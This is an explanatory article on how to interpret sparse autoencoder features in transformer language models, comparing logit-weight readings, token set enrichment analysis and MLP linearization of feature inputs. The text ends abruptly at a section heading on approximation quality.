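# When the logit weights of sparse autoencoder features mislead, and how to check them against the model's mechanism

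## What a feature's logit weights are

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, few of which a person can interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network trained to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few *features*, each of which ideally stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or statistics vocabulary. Researchers have to work out what each feature does after training, and a single SAE can have tens of thousands of them, so quick methods are attractive. One of the quickest is to list the words whose scores the feature raises when the model predicts the next word. A feature's *logit weights* are the amounts by which it changes each word's score, and computing them takes a matrix multiplication and no text.

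The list is often informative but sometimes misleading. Knowing what the logit weights measure helps explain why, and what they measure depends on how the model and the SAE work.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Its value at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands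 in large ones.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of *attention heads*, which work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes a query from the stream at the current position, and a key from the stream at that position and at each earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. The head then multiplies the mixture by its own output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The second part is the *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron), which handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, passes each resulting number, called a neuron, through a nonlinear function, then multiplies by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Because of the nonlinearity, the effect of adding something to an MLP's input depends on what else is in the input.

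After the last layer comes a *normalization* step, which brings the vector to a standard size, and then the *unembedding*, a matrix that turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the *logits*. A function named softmax converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The probabilities at a position are for the next token.

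The final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so if the normalization is held fixed, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every component that wrote to the stream. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) uses this to compute how much a single attention head contributes to the logit of a correct answer, a technique called direct logit attribution. Logit weights come from applying the same arithmetic to an SAE feature.

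### Features, encoders and decoders

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector at the place in the model where the SAE sits. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained on a one-layer transformer, feature $i$ has an activation $f_i$, and the SAE rebuilds the vector from the activations:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+b_i\big), \qquad \mathbf{x}\approx \mathbf{b}_d+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

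ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the feature's *encoder direction*, and the feature fires when $\mathbf{x}$ lies far enough along it to overcome the bias $b_i$. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's *decoder direction*, which is multiplied by the feature's activation and added to the sum. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes activation, so most features are zero on any given input. The MLP layer in that experiment had 512 neurons, and the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features. Since 4,096 directions in a 512-dimensional space cannot all be at right angles to one another, some must overlap.

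In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as a pair of directions. The encoder direction determines whether the feature activates, and the decoder direction determines what it writes, though people often speak of a feature as if it were the decoder direction alone. For SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, they found an average cosine between the two directions of about 0.8 (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular), with early layers at about 0.55. For Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's model, the values were well below Gemma's throughout. The logit-weight formula contains only the decoder direction, so it leaves out part of the feature.

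The training objective also doesn't include the model's output. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because downstream effects can then serve as a check on features that the SAE found without them. But it also means that nothing in training pushes a decoder direction to line up with any token. Any such alignment comes from the model, and a feature whose direction matches no particular token may still be a good part of the reconstruction.

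### The formula and its variants

For an SAE on the residual stream, the logit weights of feature $i$ are the unembedding matrix times the decoder direction:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_i = W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \ell_{i,v} = \mathbf{u}_v\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{u}_v$ is the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $v$. A large positive $\ell_{i,v}$ means that the decoder direction points the same way as the token's unembedding vector. When the feature fires with activation $f_i$, it adds $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to the stream, and if that addition reaches the end untouched it raises the logit of $v$ by $f_i\,\ell_{i,v}$, up to the normalization. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, compute the weights this way for SAEs on GPT-2 small, and as their title indicates the practice comes from the logit lens, an older trick of applying the unembedding to a model's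 intermediate states.

Some SAEs are not trained on the residual stream. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer model reconstructs the activations of MLP neurons, so its decoder directions must be multiplied by the MLP output matrix before the unembedding, giving logit weights of $W_U W_{\text{down}}\mathbf{d}_i$. An SAE that reconstructs what the MLP layer adds to the stream doesn't need this step. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs trained on the concatenated outputs of a layer's attention heads, before the attention output matrix $W_O$ maps them back to the stream, so their logit weights are $W_U W_O\mathbf{d}_i$. The decoder direction of these SAEs also splits into one block per head, which shows which heads the feature belongs to without looking at any tokens. Multiplying such a direction directly by the unembedding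 would be a mistake even if the dimensions matched.

Normalization is the messier variant. Written out for a common form of it, the final logits are

$$\mathbf{z} = W_U\,G\,\frac{\mathbf{h}}{s(\mathbf{h})}$$

with $\mathbf{h}$ the final residual stream, $s(\mathbf{h})$ its overall size, and $G$ a diagonal matrix of learned gains, one per entry. (The older form, layer norm, subtracts the mean of the entries first.) The share of feature $i$ is then $f_i\,W_U G\,\mathbf{d}_i/s(\mathbf{h})$. The gains are fixed numbers, and Elhage and colleagues point out that one can merge them into the neighbouring matrix. The size $s(\mathbf{h})$ is different, since it depends on everything else in the stream and changes from prompt to prompt. No calculation from weights alone can supply it.

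Papers treat the final normalization differently. Bloom and Lin's formula has no normalization term. Bricken and colleagues include a projection that removes the mean and a diagonal matrix that approximates the scaling. Liu and Deng apply the model's final normalization to the decoder direction on its own, as if the feature were the only thing in the stream. The division step in normalization multiplies all of a single feature's weights by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the order of the tokens. Leaving out the gains can change the order, unless the software has already folded them into $W_U$, so two published top-ten lists for the same feature may differ for this reason alone.

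Liu and Deng tested whether normalizing one feature at a time distorts their rankings. Across 128 attention heads in Gemma-2-9B, the layer averages of the rank correlation between normalized and unnormalized scores ran from about 0.88 to 0.98. This suggests that normalization largely preserves the ordering of features by their attention scores. They did not test the ordering of tokens within one feature's logit weights.

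Comparing the size of logit weights between features also requires care, because it depends on how the decoder directions are scaled. Doubling $\mathbf{d}_i$ and halving $f_i$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles every logit weight of the feature. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length one.

Bloom and Lin plotted the distributions of logit weights for features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Most had a roughly bell-shaped bulk with some outliers, which often formed a recognizable group of tokens. In one typical feature, the tokens with the highest weights had a statistics theme, but Bloom and Lin could make no sense of those with the lowest weights, which is common. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the bulk is largely *interference*, small weights that would ideally be zero but that the model cannot remove because so many directions share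 the space. Sorting the vocabulary by logit weight always produces a top ten, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether those tokens are far above the bulk or only at its upper edge.

### From logit weights to probabilities

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the prediction, because the resulting factor cancels in the softmax. A feature with a weight of 5 on every token would therefore have no direct effect on the prediction. Only differences between weights matter, so the zero point is a convention. Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's weights so that the median is zero. Chughtai and colleagues subtract the mean from the logits, and *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) centres the logits over the allowed outputs for the same reason. A positive weight then means that the feature raises a token's logit relative to the typical token's, but the token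 doesn't necessarily become more likely.

How much a feature raises a token's probability also depends on the token's probability without the feature. Suppose a feature has weight 3 on token A, weight 1 on token B and weight 0 on everything else, and that without the feature the model gives A a probability of 0.0001 and B a probability of 0.30. Now let the feature fire with activation 1, and assume the weights already include the normalization. The odds of A against any zero-weight token rise by a factor of $e^3\approx 20$, and those of B by $e\approx 2.7$. After dividing by the new total (about 1.52), A has a probability of 0.0013 and B has 0.54. The feature has made the model predict B, even though A ranks first by logit weight.

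The outcome also turns on how strongly the feature fires:

| Activation | Probability of A | Probability of B | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

A draws level with B at an activation of about 4, and beyond that B loses probability in spite of its positive weight. For a small change in activation the rule is

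$$\frac{dp_v}{df} = p_v\,\big(\ell_v - \bar{\ell}\,\big), \qquad \bar{\ell}=\sum_u p_u\,\ell_u$$

A token's probability rises if its weight is above the probability-weighted average of all tokens' weights, and the rise is proportional to the token's current probability. At activation 0 in the example, the rate is about 0.21 for B and 0.0003 for A. The logit weights correctly describe the feature's effect on logits, but their ranking can mislead readers who use it to predict what the model will output.

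With this gap in mind, Bricken and colleagues listed three ways logit weights could overstate a feature's importance. The weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by realistic activations. The feature might fire only where other features have already made the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely, as with token A. Or the linear approximation of the normalization might be poor. They checked by removing features while the model ran, and concluded that none of the three was a problem in practice. The test used a one-layer model and features picked partly because they were easy to analyse.

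Some models, such as Gemma-2-2B, pass their final logits through a *softcap*, a function that squeezes large values towards a ceiling, before the softmax. Adding a given amount to a token's logit before the cap therefore changes the capped logit less if the original logit was already extreme. For this reason, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses Gemma-2-2B's logit weights only to describe the shape of a feature's effect, and does not compare their absolute size across model families.

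### Four things "what does this feature do?" can mean

People who disagree about a feature are often answering different questions. Four such questions are what makes the feature fire, what its *direct effect* on the logits is (through the residual stream alone, with the outputs of later layers held fixed), what its *total effect* is once all later layers have responded, and which later components use it. The logit weights $W_U\mathbf{d}_i$ give only the direct effect, because they are computed from just the feature's decoder direction and the unembedding.

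The encoder direction and everything upstream that shapes $\mathbf{x}$ determine when a feature fires. The usual evidence is a set of *max-activating examples*, the passages in a corpus on which the feature fires most strongly. Liu and Deng also offer a method that needs no corpus, in which they multiply the encoder direction by the token embeddings to see which input tokens would activate the feature. Either kind of evidence can differ from the logit weights without contradicting them, because a feature fires in response to the text so far, while its logit weights concern the next token. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the first fragment of a Chinese character that the tokenizer has split in two and predicts the second fragment, so its input and output token lists should differ. Bloom and Lin found a subtler case in GPT-2 small, where either list alone would give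 an odd picture of a feature whose high weights include male names and titles such as "Mr", but which seems to fire mostly on punctuation after a "he" or "his".

Measuring a feature's total effect takes an experiment, usually *ablation*, which means removing the feature or replacing its value during a run and seeing what changes. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, run the model twice from the SAE's layer onward, once from the full reconstruction and once from the reconstruction with a single feature set to zero, and subtract the first set of logits from the second. They start from the reconstruction rather than the original activation so that the SAE's errors cancel. Removing the feature changes the activation along its decoder direction, but later attention heads and MLP layers then respond to that change in ways that depend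 on the rest of the text. Ablation therefore gives a separate vector of logit changes for each context, whereas the logit weights are one vector for all contexts.

In the one-layer model, an MLP feature's direct and total effects on the logits are nearly the same, because only normalization and unembedding come after it. In a deeper model they can differ. When they do, the logit weights may still describe the direct path accurately, but it is wrong to assume that this path carries most of the effect. Ablation also has a limitation, as Liu and Deng note. Setting a feature to zero removes what the decoder writes, so it cannot test a claim about what makes the feature fire.

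To find which later components use a feature, one can use what Elhage and colleagues call *virtual weights*. All layers read from and add to the same stream, so multiplying an earlier component's output weights by a later component's input weights gives the virtual weights between them, however many layers lie in between. Logit weights are the special case in which the later component is the unembedding. Liu and Deng instead use the next layer's attention heads as the later component. For each head, they multiply the decoder direction by the query matrix, which shows how the feature changes what the head attends to from the feature's position, and by the key matrix, which shows how the feature changes how much later positions attend to that position.

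A feature can do precise work of this kind even when its decoder direction doesn't line up with any recognizable token. Ranking its logit weights will still produce a top-ten list of tokens. If that list conflicts with a circuit-level explanation, the conflict differs from the other two because the tokens may simply be interference. A better estimate of the feature's effect on the next word would not help explain it.

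## The case for reading a feature by the tokens it promotes

Logit weights can be computed without a corpus or a second model, whereas naming a feature from the text that makes it fire takes a good deal of work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) recorded activations on 50,000 fragments of web text and showed GPT-4 five of the twenty fragments on which a feature fired most strongly. GPT-4 wrote an explanation, GPT-3.5 used it to guess the feature's activations on ten more fragments, and the feature's score was the correlation between the guesses and the true values.

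The saving matters most for rare features. The procedure that Cunningham and colleagues followed skips any feature whose activation varies on fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. Of the 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 292 fired on less than one in a million dataset examples, so a search for max-activating examples may return almost nothing, while their logit weights are as easy to compute as any other feature's. (So are the weights of the 168 features that never fired on 100 million examples. Logit weights don't reveal whether a feature is ever active.)

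Defenders of the method can also argue that it is more than a shortcut, because it addresses what a feature does in the model and not just when it fires. Liu and Deng call the usual reading from activations correlational, because a list of contexts doesn't show what would change in the model's computation if the feature were absent. In one experiment, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the activations of the scrambled model. Many of the resulting features still fired on a single word, such as "span" or "file", and others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as LaTeX or code. Even a scrambled network preserves some of the structure of its input text, so a tidy set of max-activating examples may reflect nothing the model learned. Logit weights are less open to this objection, because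 any match between the text a feature fires on and the tokens it promotes comes from the model and not from the SAE's training.

Some features also make more sense when read by the tokens they promote. One of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the token "the", each in a different context. Different nouns follow "the" in a mathematics paper than in a novel, so a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, though an odd category of input, is useful for predicting the next word. Cunningham and colleagues found three features that fire on apostrophes in different contexts, with different likely next tokens. One fires in words like "we'll" and another in words like "won't".

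Researchers disagree about how far the causal argument goes. EleutherAI, a research group that builds tools for explaining features automatically, treats the top promoted tokens as capturing a feature's causal effects and uses them to sharpen explanations drawn from activations. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) praise the technique because it needs no labelled data or trained classifier, but they class its evidence as correlational and recommend such lightweight methods for screening and generating hypotheses. Both views are partly right, because the weights give the feature's effect along the direct path but can't show whether that effect matters in an actual run. When Liu and Deng removed features whose top tokens formed a coherent group, the top token's logit usually moved much more than when they removed comparison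 features.

### From the logit lens to sparse features

The method grew out of an observation about whole activation vectors. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied the unembedding to the output of each layer of GPT-2, as though the model had stopped there. The top tokens were sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers, but by the middle of the network they were usually sensible guesses at the next word, which later layers seemed to refine.

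This result isn't guaranteed, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same predictions, while its intermediate states would unembed to gibberish. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't behave this way. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the coordinates the same across layers. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. Reading a middle-layer feature by its logit weights means comparing its decoder direction with the unembedding, which only makes sense if the coordinates persist to the final layer.

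The post included an example that the lens handles badly. In a text where the phrase "when people say plasma" comes up twice, GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens ranks the word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept the information in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode. In nostalgebraist's words, the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

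Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to single features and put the logit weights beside the max-activating examples. Most of the weights of their Arabic feature lie in a hump around zero, but a second, much smaller hump far to the right contains Arabic characters and tokens that encode parts of them. A DNA feature, which fires on long strings of the letters A, T, C and G, has top tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC". For a feature that fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, the two humps overlap. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokens such as "fr", which is a plausible piece of base64 but also an abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the feature to raise it only modestly.

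They tested these readings by intervening on the features. Setting the Arabic feature to zero hurt the model's predictions of Arabic tokens, and holding features at a high value made the model produce text that fitted their interpretations. They also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed, and found a matching Arabic feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. The two features' logit weights agreed less well overall, but Arabic tokens stood out in both models, and the disagreement lay mostly in the hump near zero. This supports the view that the model learned the outliers and that the hump is largely interference.

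Bricken and colleagues had picked these features for being easy to analyse, so they also ran a broader test. Claude, Anthropic's language model, had earlier written an explanation of each feature from examples of its activations. Given that explanation, Claude had to judge whether the feature promotes a token Claude had not seen. Half of the tokens came from the top of the feature's logit weights and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for individual neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. So in the one-layer model, knowing when a typical feature fires helps predict what it promotes. But Claude made enough errors that the two could still often be mismatched, and logit weights are most likely to be informative in a one-layer model.

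Cunningham and colleagues, who worked with deeper models, found that removing an apostrophe feature lowered the logit of a following "s" more than that of any other token, which makes sense for possessives and for words like "let's". People sometimes cite this feature as a success for logit weights, but ablation measures the feature's total effect, and its logit weights could in principle look different.

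Their closing-parenthesis feature is a better example. It is in the last layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and when they multiplied its direction by the unembedding, the top tokens were all variants of a closing parenthesis. No attention head or MLP layer follows, so the logit weights describe the feature's total effect almost exactly, as they do in a one-layer model. The advantage of SAE features over other decompositions, as measured by the GPT-4 procedure, which explains features from their activations, shrank with depth and nearly vanished in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, among other reasons, that late features are often best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given.

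### The shape of the whole distribution

Bloom and Lin looked further from the output, at layer 8 of the twelve in GPT-2 small. They had already published SAEs for the model, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, had dashboards for more than 300,000 of them. Each dashboard had a histogram of the feature's logit weights. In March 2024 they proposed describing these histograms with three standard statistics. If $\mu$ is the mean of a feature's weights over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, the other two are

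$$\text{skewness}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_v\left(\frac{\ell_v-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3,\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_v\left(\frac{\ell_v-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

The standard deviation measures how widely the weights spread. Skewness cubes each weight's deviation from the mean, which keeps its sign, so skewness is positive when the long tail is on the right (a minority of tokens gets a large boost) and negative when it is on the left. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, which makes it sensitive to outliers on either side. A normal distribution has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3.

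An idealized case shows what these numbers pick out. Suppose a feature changes the logits of one group of tokens by exactly 1 and leaves all the others alone. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives the following:

| What the feature does | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 closing-bracket tokens | 0.014 | 71 | about 5,000 |
| Raises the 2,775 all-capitals tokens | 0.23 | 3.9 | 16 |
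| Raises the 17,122 tokens without a leading space | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Lowers a fifth of the vocabulary | 0.40 | −1.5 | 3.3 |

Real features are much less extreme, because interference spreads the remaining weights into a bell shape. But the four rows correspond roughly to the four groups that Bloom and Lin found when they plotted skewness against kurtosis. *Local context features* have low standard deviation and very high kurtosis, and the most visible ones promote tokens that close a bracket or a quotation. *Prediction features* have high skewness and moderate standard deviation, and promote recognizable sets of tokens such as digits, words in capitals or verbs of one form. *Partition features* have high standard deviation and low kurtosis. The weights of the clearest ones form two humps, which separate tokens by whether they begin with a space or a capital letter. *Suppression features*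 have negative skewness and low kurtosis, and lower the logits of a set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier used similar names for neurons in GPT-2.

Bloom and Lin set no exact thresholds for these groups, did not count the features in each, and weren't sure that a clear boundary separates suppression features from partition features. The grouping is useful here because it identifies partition features, whose effects are spread over tens of thousands of tokens and can't be shown in a list of ten.

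### Token set enrichment analysis

The shape of a feature's logit weight distribution can show that the feature promotes some set of tokens, but not which set. To identify the set, Bloom and Lin adapted gene set enrichment analysis from biology. That test starts from a ranking of genes, for instance by how much more active they are in cancer cells than in healthy ones, and checks whether the genes in a known set lie unusually near the top. *Token set enrichment analysis* does the same with tokens ranked by logit weight.

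The procedure begins with sets of tokens that a feature might promote. Bloom and Lin used simple text patterns (tokens that start with a space, tokens made of digits), parts of speech assigned by an automatic tagger, and the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls. They then computed an enrichment score for every feature and every set by going through the tokens from the highest weight to the lowest. A running sum goes up at each token in the set and down at each token outside it.

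In the simplest version of such a score, the steps up add to 1, the steps down add to −1, and the score is the running sum's greatest distance from zero. For example, with a vocabulary of six tokens and a set of two, each token in the set adds 1/2 and each other token subtracts 1/4. If the two members rank first and third, the sum runs 0.50, 0.25, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25, 0, and the score is 0.75. If they rank second and fifth, the score is only 0.25. A high score therefore requires the set as a whole to rank toward one end, and a large set won't get one just because a few of its members rank at the very top.

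After computing the scores, Bloom and Lin plotted them to find features that stood out, then inspected those features by drawing separate histograms for tokens inside and outside the set. They limited the plots to the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, and they did not calculate p-values or correct for the large number of tests. Some sets also generally scored higher than others. The scores are therefore best used to find candidates, as Bloom and Lin did.

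### What a list of ten tokens hides

The case studies show that a top-ten list can misrepresent even a feature's direct effect on the logits. On its dashboard, feature 89 seemed to promote tokens made of a space and two capital letters. But it had a high enrichment score for all-capitals tokens, and the histogram showed that it boosted many of them, whatever their length. Bloom and Lin then looked at the text on which the feature fires and found that it seemed to improve the model's predictions before longer words in capitals as well. The set contains 2,775 tokens, so a top-ten list covers less than half a percent of it. The top ten may share some further property by chance, or because the feature slightly favours tokens with that property, and a reader who looks for what they have in common will describe the feature too narrowly.

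The list of top tokens for feature 4467 had no obvious pattern. When Bloom and Lin coloured the histogram by whether each token begins with a space, the two groups separated, making it clear that the feature promotes tokens without a leading space. These tokens usually continue a word or follow punctuation. They have no shared meaning, so someone looking for a theme in the top ten would probably have called the feature uninterpretable.

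The feature with the highest score, number 5382, promotes verbs ending in "-ing". Its histogram had some outliers, tokens labeled as "-ing" verbs that the feature did not promote. These were words like "Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the tagger had mistaken for verbs, so the logit weights were more reliable here than the labels.

Enrichment scores can mislead too. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, but most English verbs use the same form for both, so the two scores mostly reflect the same tokens. Separating them would require comparing pairs such as "began" and "begun", which Bloom and Lin did not do.

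Feature 2896, the feature from the previous section that seems to fire mostly on punctuation after "he" or "his", is the more serious case. Its scores indicated that it promotes boys' names and not girls' names. But the common boys' names were not the tokens it promoted most, and its ten lowest weights were on strongly female terms. Bloom and Lin concluded that the feature has to do with gender and isn't a name feature. The boys' names scored high because they are male. An enrichment test can only score the sets in its library, and this library contained no broader set of male terms that could have scored higher.

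### Bloom and Lin's caveats and a stronger later claim

Feature 18206, a matching feature for girls' names, showed a different problem. It promotes names such as "Nicole" and "Louise", and it also fires on female names, most strongly on the second piece of a name that the tokenizer has split, such as the "ole" of "Carole". GPT-2 has *tied embeddings*, meaning that it uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. If a feature's decoder direction resembles the embedding of "Carol" because the feature detects that name in the input, the feature automatically has a high logit weight for "Carol". The weight may then reflect only that the name is present, without helping the model predict it. Bloom and Lin were unsure what was happening with 18206.

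Tied embeddings also weaken the earlier argument that agreement between a feature's inputs and outputs must be learned, because a shared matrix can produce some agreement that serves no predictive purpose. It is hard to say how often this happens. nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's intermediate states almost never unembed to the input token as the top guess, which suggests that the effect is usually weak. But the input token often stayed within the top few thousand of the ranking, and the unusual word "plasma" was preserved strikingly well. An SAE could isolate this remaining information about the input token as a feature.

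The main limit of the method, which Bloom and Lin acknowledged, is that a feature's direct contribution to the logits doesn't capture its whole effect. They warned against reading too much into the results. They left for future work both the comparison of direct effects with total effects and the question of what to make of features that barely interact with the unembedding. They also studied only one layer of one small model in detail.

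Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, credit Bloom and Lin with the idea but make a much stronger claim for it, treating a feature's top 20 tokens as "a faithful explanation of the feature's role". They cite earlier research that treats the logit lens as informative about a model's computations and weights. They then use the same 20 tokens to measure both how closely a feature tracks its input and how far steering with it changes the output, so both measurements depend on the list being right. Their claim would need support from the comparison with total effects that Bloom and Lin left undone.

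## The case for reading a feature by how it is computed

In early 2024 Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda developed a method for reverse-engineering what makes a feature fire. They held that logit weights only sometimes give a good first idea of how the model uses a feature, so it helps to compare them with the reverse-engineered account. They tried the method on five features in a one-layer and a two-layer toy transformer. The work took two weeks, and they called it preliminary.

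They had several reasons for wanting such an account. Max-activating examples come from a corpus, so they may miss inputs that activate the feature but are rare in that corpus. One of their five features turned out to respond to an unrelated Hindi character as well. If a model had a feature for whether a job candidate would perform well, tracing how the feature is computed might show that it depends on race or gender, which a list of promoted tokens would not show. Features in two models can also fire on the same ordinary text through different mechanisms, then behave differently on unusual text.

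One argument for logit weights is that some features, such as those for "the" in different kinds of text, are easier to understand by the tokens they promote. An accurate description of such a feature's inputs could be long and disorganized, while its logit weights could be easy to read. This argument is weaker for deeper models, where most MLP layers also affect the output through later layers.

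### Tracing a feature back through an MLP layer

The five features come after an MLP layer, so they are not linear functions of the residual stream. If they were, we could find each earlier component's contribution by taking the dot product of the feature's direction with that component's term, because the stream is a sum. Each of the one-layer model's 1,024 MLP neurons applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to its own weighted sum of the stream's 512 entries, and a typical SAE feature depends on many neurons at once.

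*MLP linearization* deals with this by replacing the layer with its gradient at one input. Let $\mathbf{m}$ be the residual stream entering the MLP, and let $a_i(\mathbf{m})$ be the feature's score before the SAE's own ReLU. At a chosen token in a chosen prompt, where the stream has the value $\mathbf{m}_0$,

$$\mathbf{n}_i=\nabla_{\mathbf{m}}\,a_i(\mathbf{m}_0),\qquad a_i(\mathbf{m})\approx a_i(\mathbf{m}_0)+\mathbf{n}_i\cdot(\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{m}_0)$$

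The vector $\mathbf{n}_i$ is a direction in the residual stream that stands in for the feature. For an SAE on the neuron activations, and leaving normalization aside for now, it works out as

$$\mathbf{n}_i=W_{\text{up}}^{\top}\big(\sigma'(\mathbf{z}_0)\odot\mathbf{e}_i\big)$$

where $W_{\text{up}}$ is the MLP's input matrix, $\mathbf{z}_0$ the list of neuron inputs at $\mathbf{m}_0$, $\sigma'$ the slope of GELU, and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. For an SAE on the MLP layer's output, as in the two-layer model, $W_{\text{down}}^{\top}\mathbf{e}_i$ takes the place of $\mathbf{e}_i$. Only the slopes depend on the prompt. A neuron's slope is close to 1 if the neuron is strongly on and close to 0 if it is strongly off, so $\mathbf{n}_i$ is roughly the feature's encoder direction carried back through whichever neurons are on at that moment.

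The choice of $\mathbf{m}_0$ therefore matters. Suppose a feature reads a single ReLU neuron whose input is −1. The slope there is zero, so the linear approximation predicts that adding 3 to the input will do nothing, but the neuron's output rises from 0 to 2. The method descends from *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023), which traced back differences between logits, such as "she" minus "he", instead of SAE features. To avoid flat regions, Dunefsky and Cohan took one input with a negative score and one with a positive score, searched the line between them for the point where the score crosses zero, and took the gradient there. For SAE features, Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues used inputs on which the feature fires strongly.

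### What one can do with the traced-back direction

The simplest use is *de-embedding*, which multiplies the direction by the input embeddings. If $\mathbf{t}_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, its de-embedding score is

$$s_{i,v}=\mathbf{t}_v\cdot\mathbf{n}_i$$

De-embedding scores a token with a dot product, as logit weights do with $\mathbf{u}_v\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, but at the input end of the model. The top tokens are those that should make the feature fire when they are at the current position, rather than those the feature makes more likely at the next one. The score covers only the *direct path* from the token's embedding straight into the MLP layer, and leaves out attention. Like logit weights, de-embedding always produces a top ten, even if none of those tokens stands out from the rest.

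Attention needs a further step. At position $j$, head $h$ adds up the streams $\mathbf{x}_k$ from positions $k$, each weighted by the attention $A^h_{jk}$ it receives and multiplied by the head's combined value and output matrix $W^h_{OV}$. Taking the dot product with $\mathbf{n}_i$ splits the head's effect on the feature into one number for each source token:

$$c_{h,k}=A^h_{jk}\;\mathbf{n}_i\cdot\big(W^h_{OV}\,\mathbf{x}_k\big)=A^h_{jk}\;\big(W_{OV}^{h\,\top}\mathbf{n}_i\big)\cdot\mathbf{x}_k$$

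Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues call this *direct score attribution*, by analogy with direct logit attribution. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a token whose dot product is 5, and 0.4 on a token whose dot product is −1, the tokens contribute 3.0 and −0.4.

The right-hand form contains a new direction, $W_{OV}^{h\,\top}\mathbf{n}_i$. De-embedding it gives a list of tokens that would activate the feature if the head attended to them, but doesn't show whether the head attends to them. For one feature, an apostrophe ranked high on a head's list but contributed little in a real prompt because the head attended more to another token. To see where a head attends, the researchers separately computed its attention scores for pairs of tokens that seemed relevant.

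In a model with more than one layer, we can also trace the direction $\mathbf{n}_i$ back to an earlier SAE. The dot product $\mathbf{n}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_k$, where $\mathbf{d}_k$ is the decoder direction of an earlier feature $k$, estimates how much one unit of feature $k$ adds to the score of feature $i$. This is what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight, except that it passes through a linearized MLP. Such weights are most useful if a few earlier features account for most of the score, but for the one feature on which the researchers tried this, hundreds of earlier features had sizeable weights.

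One can instead continue back to the input embeddings by linearizing every MLP layer along the path. But the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth, and each linearized layer adds error. Transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLP layers, later offered a way to avoid using the gradient.

### How good the approximation is

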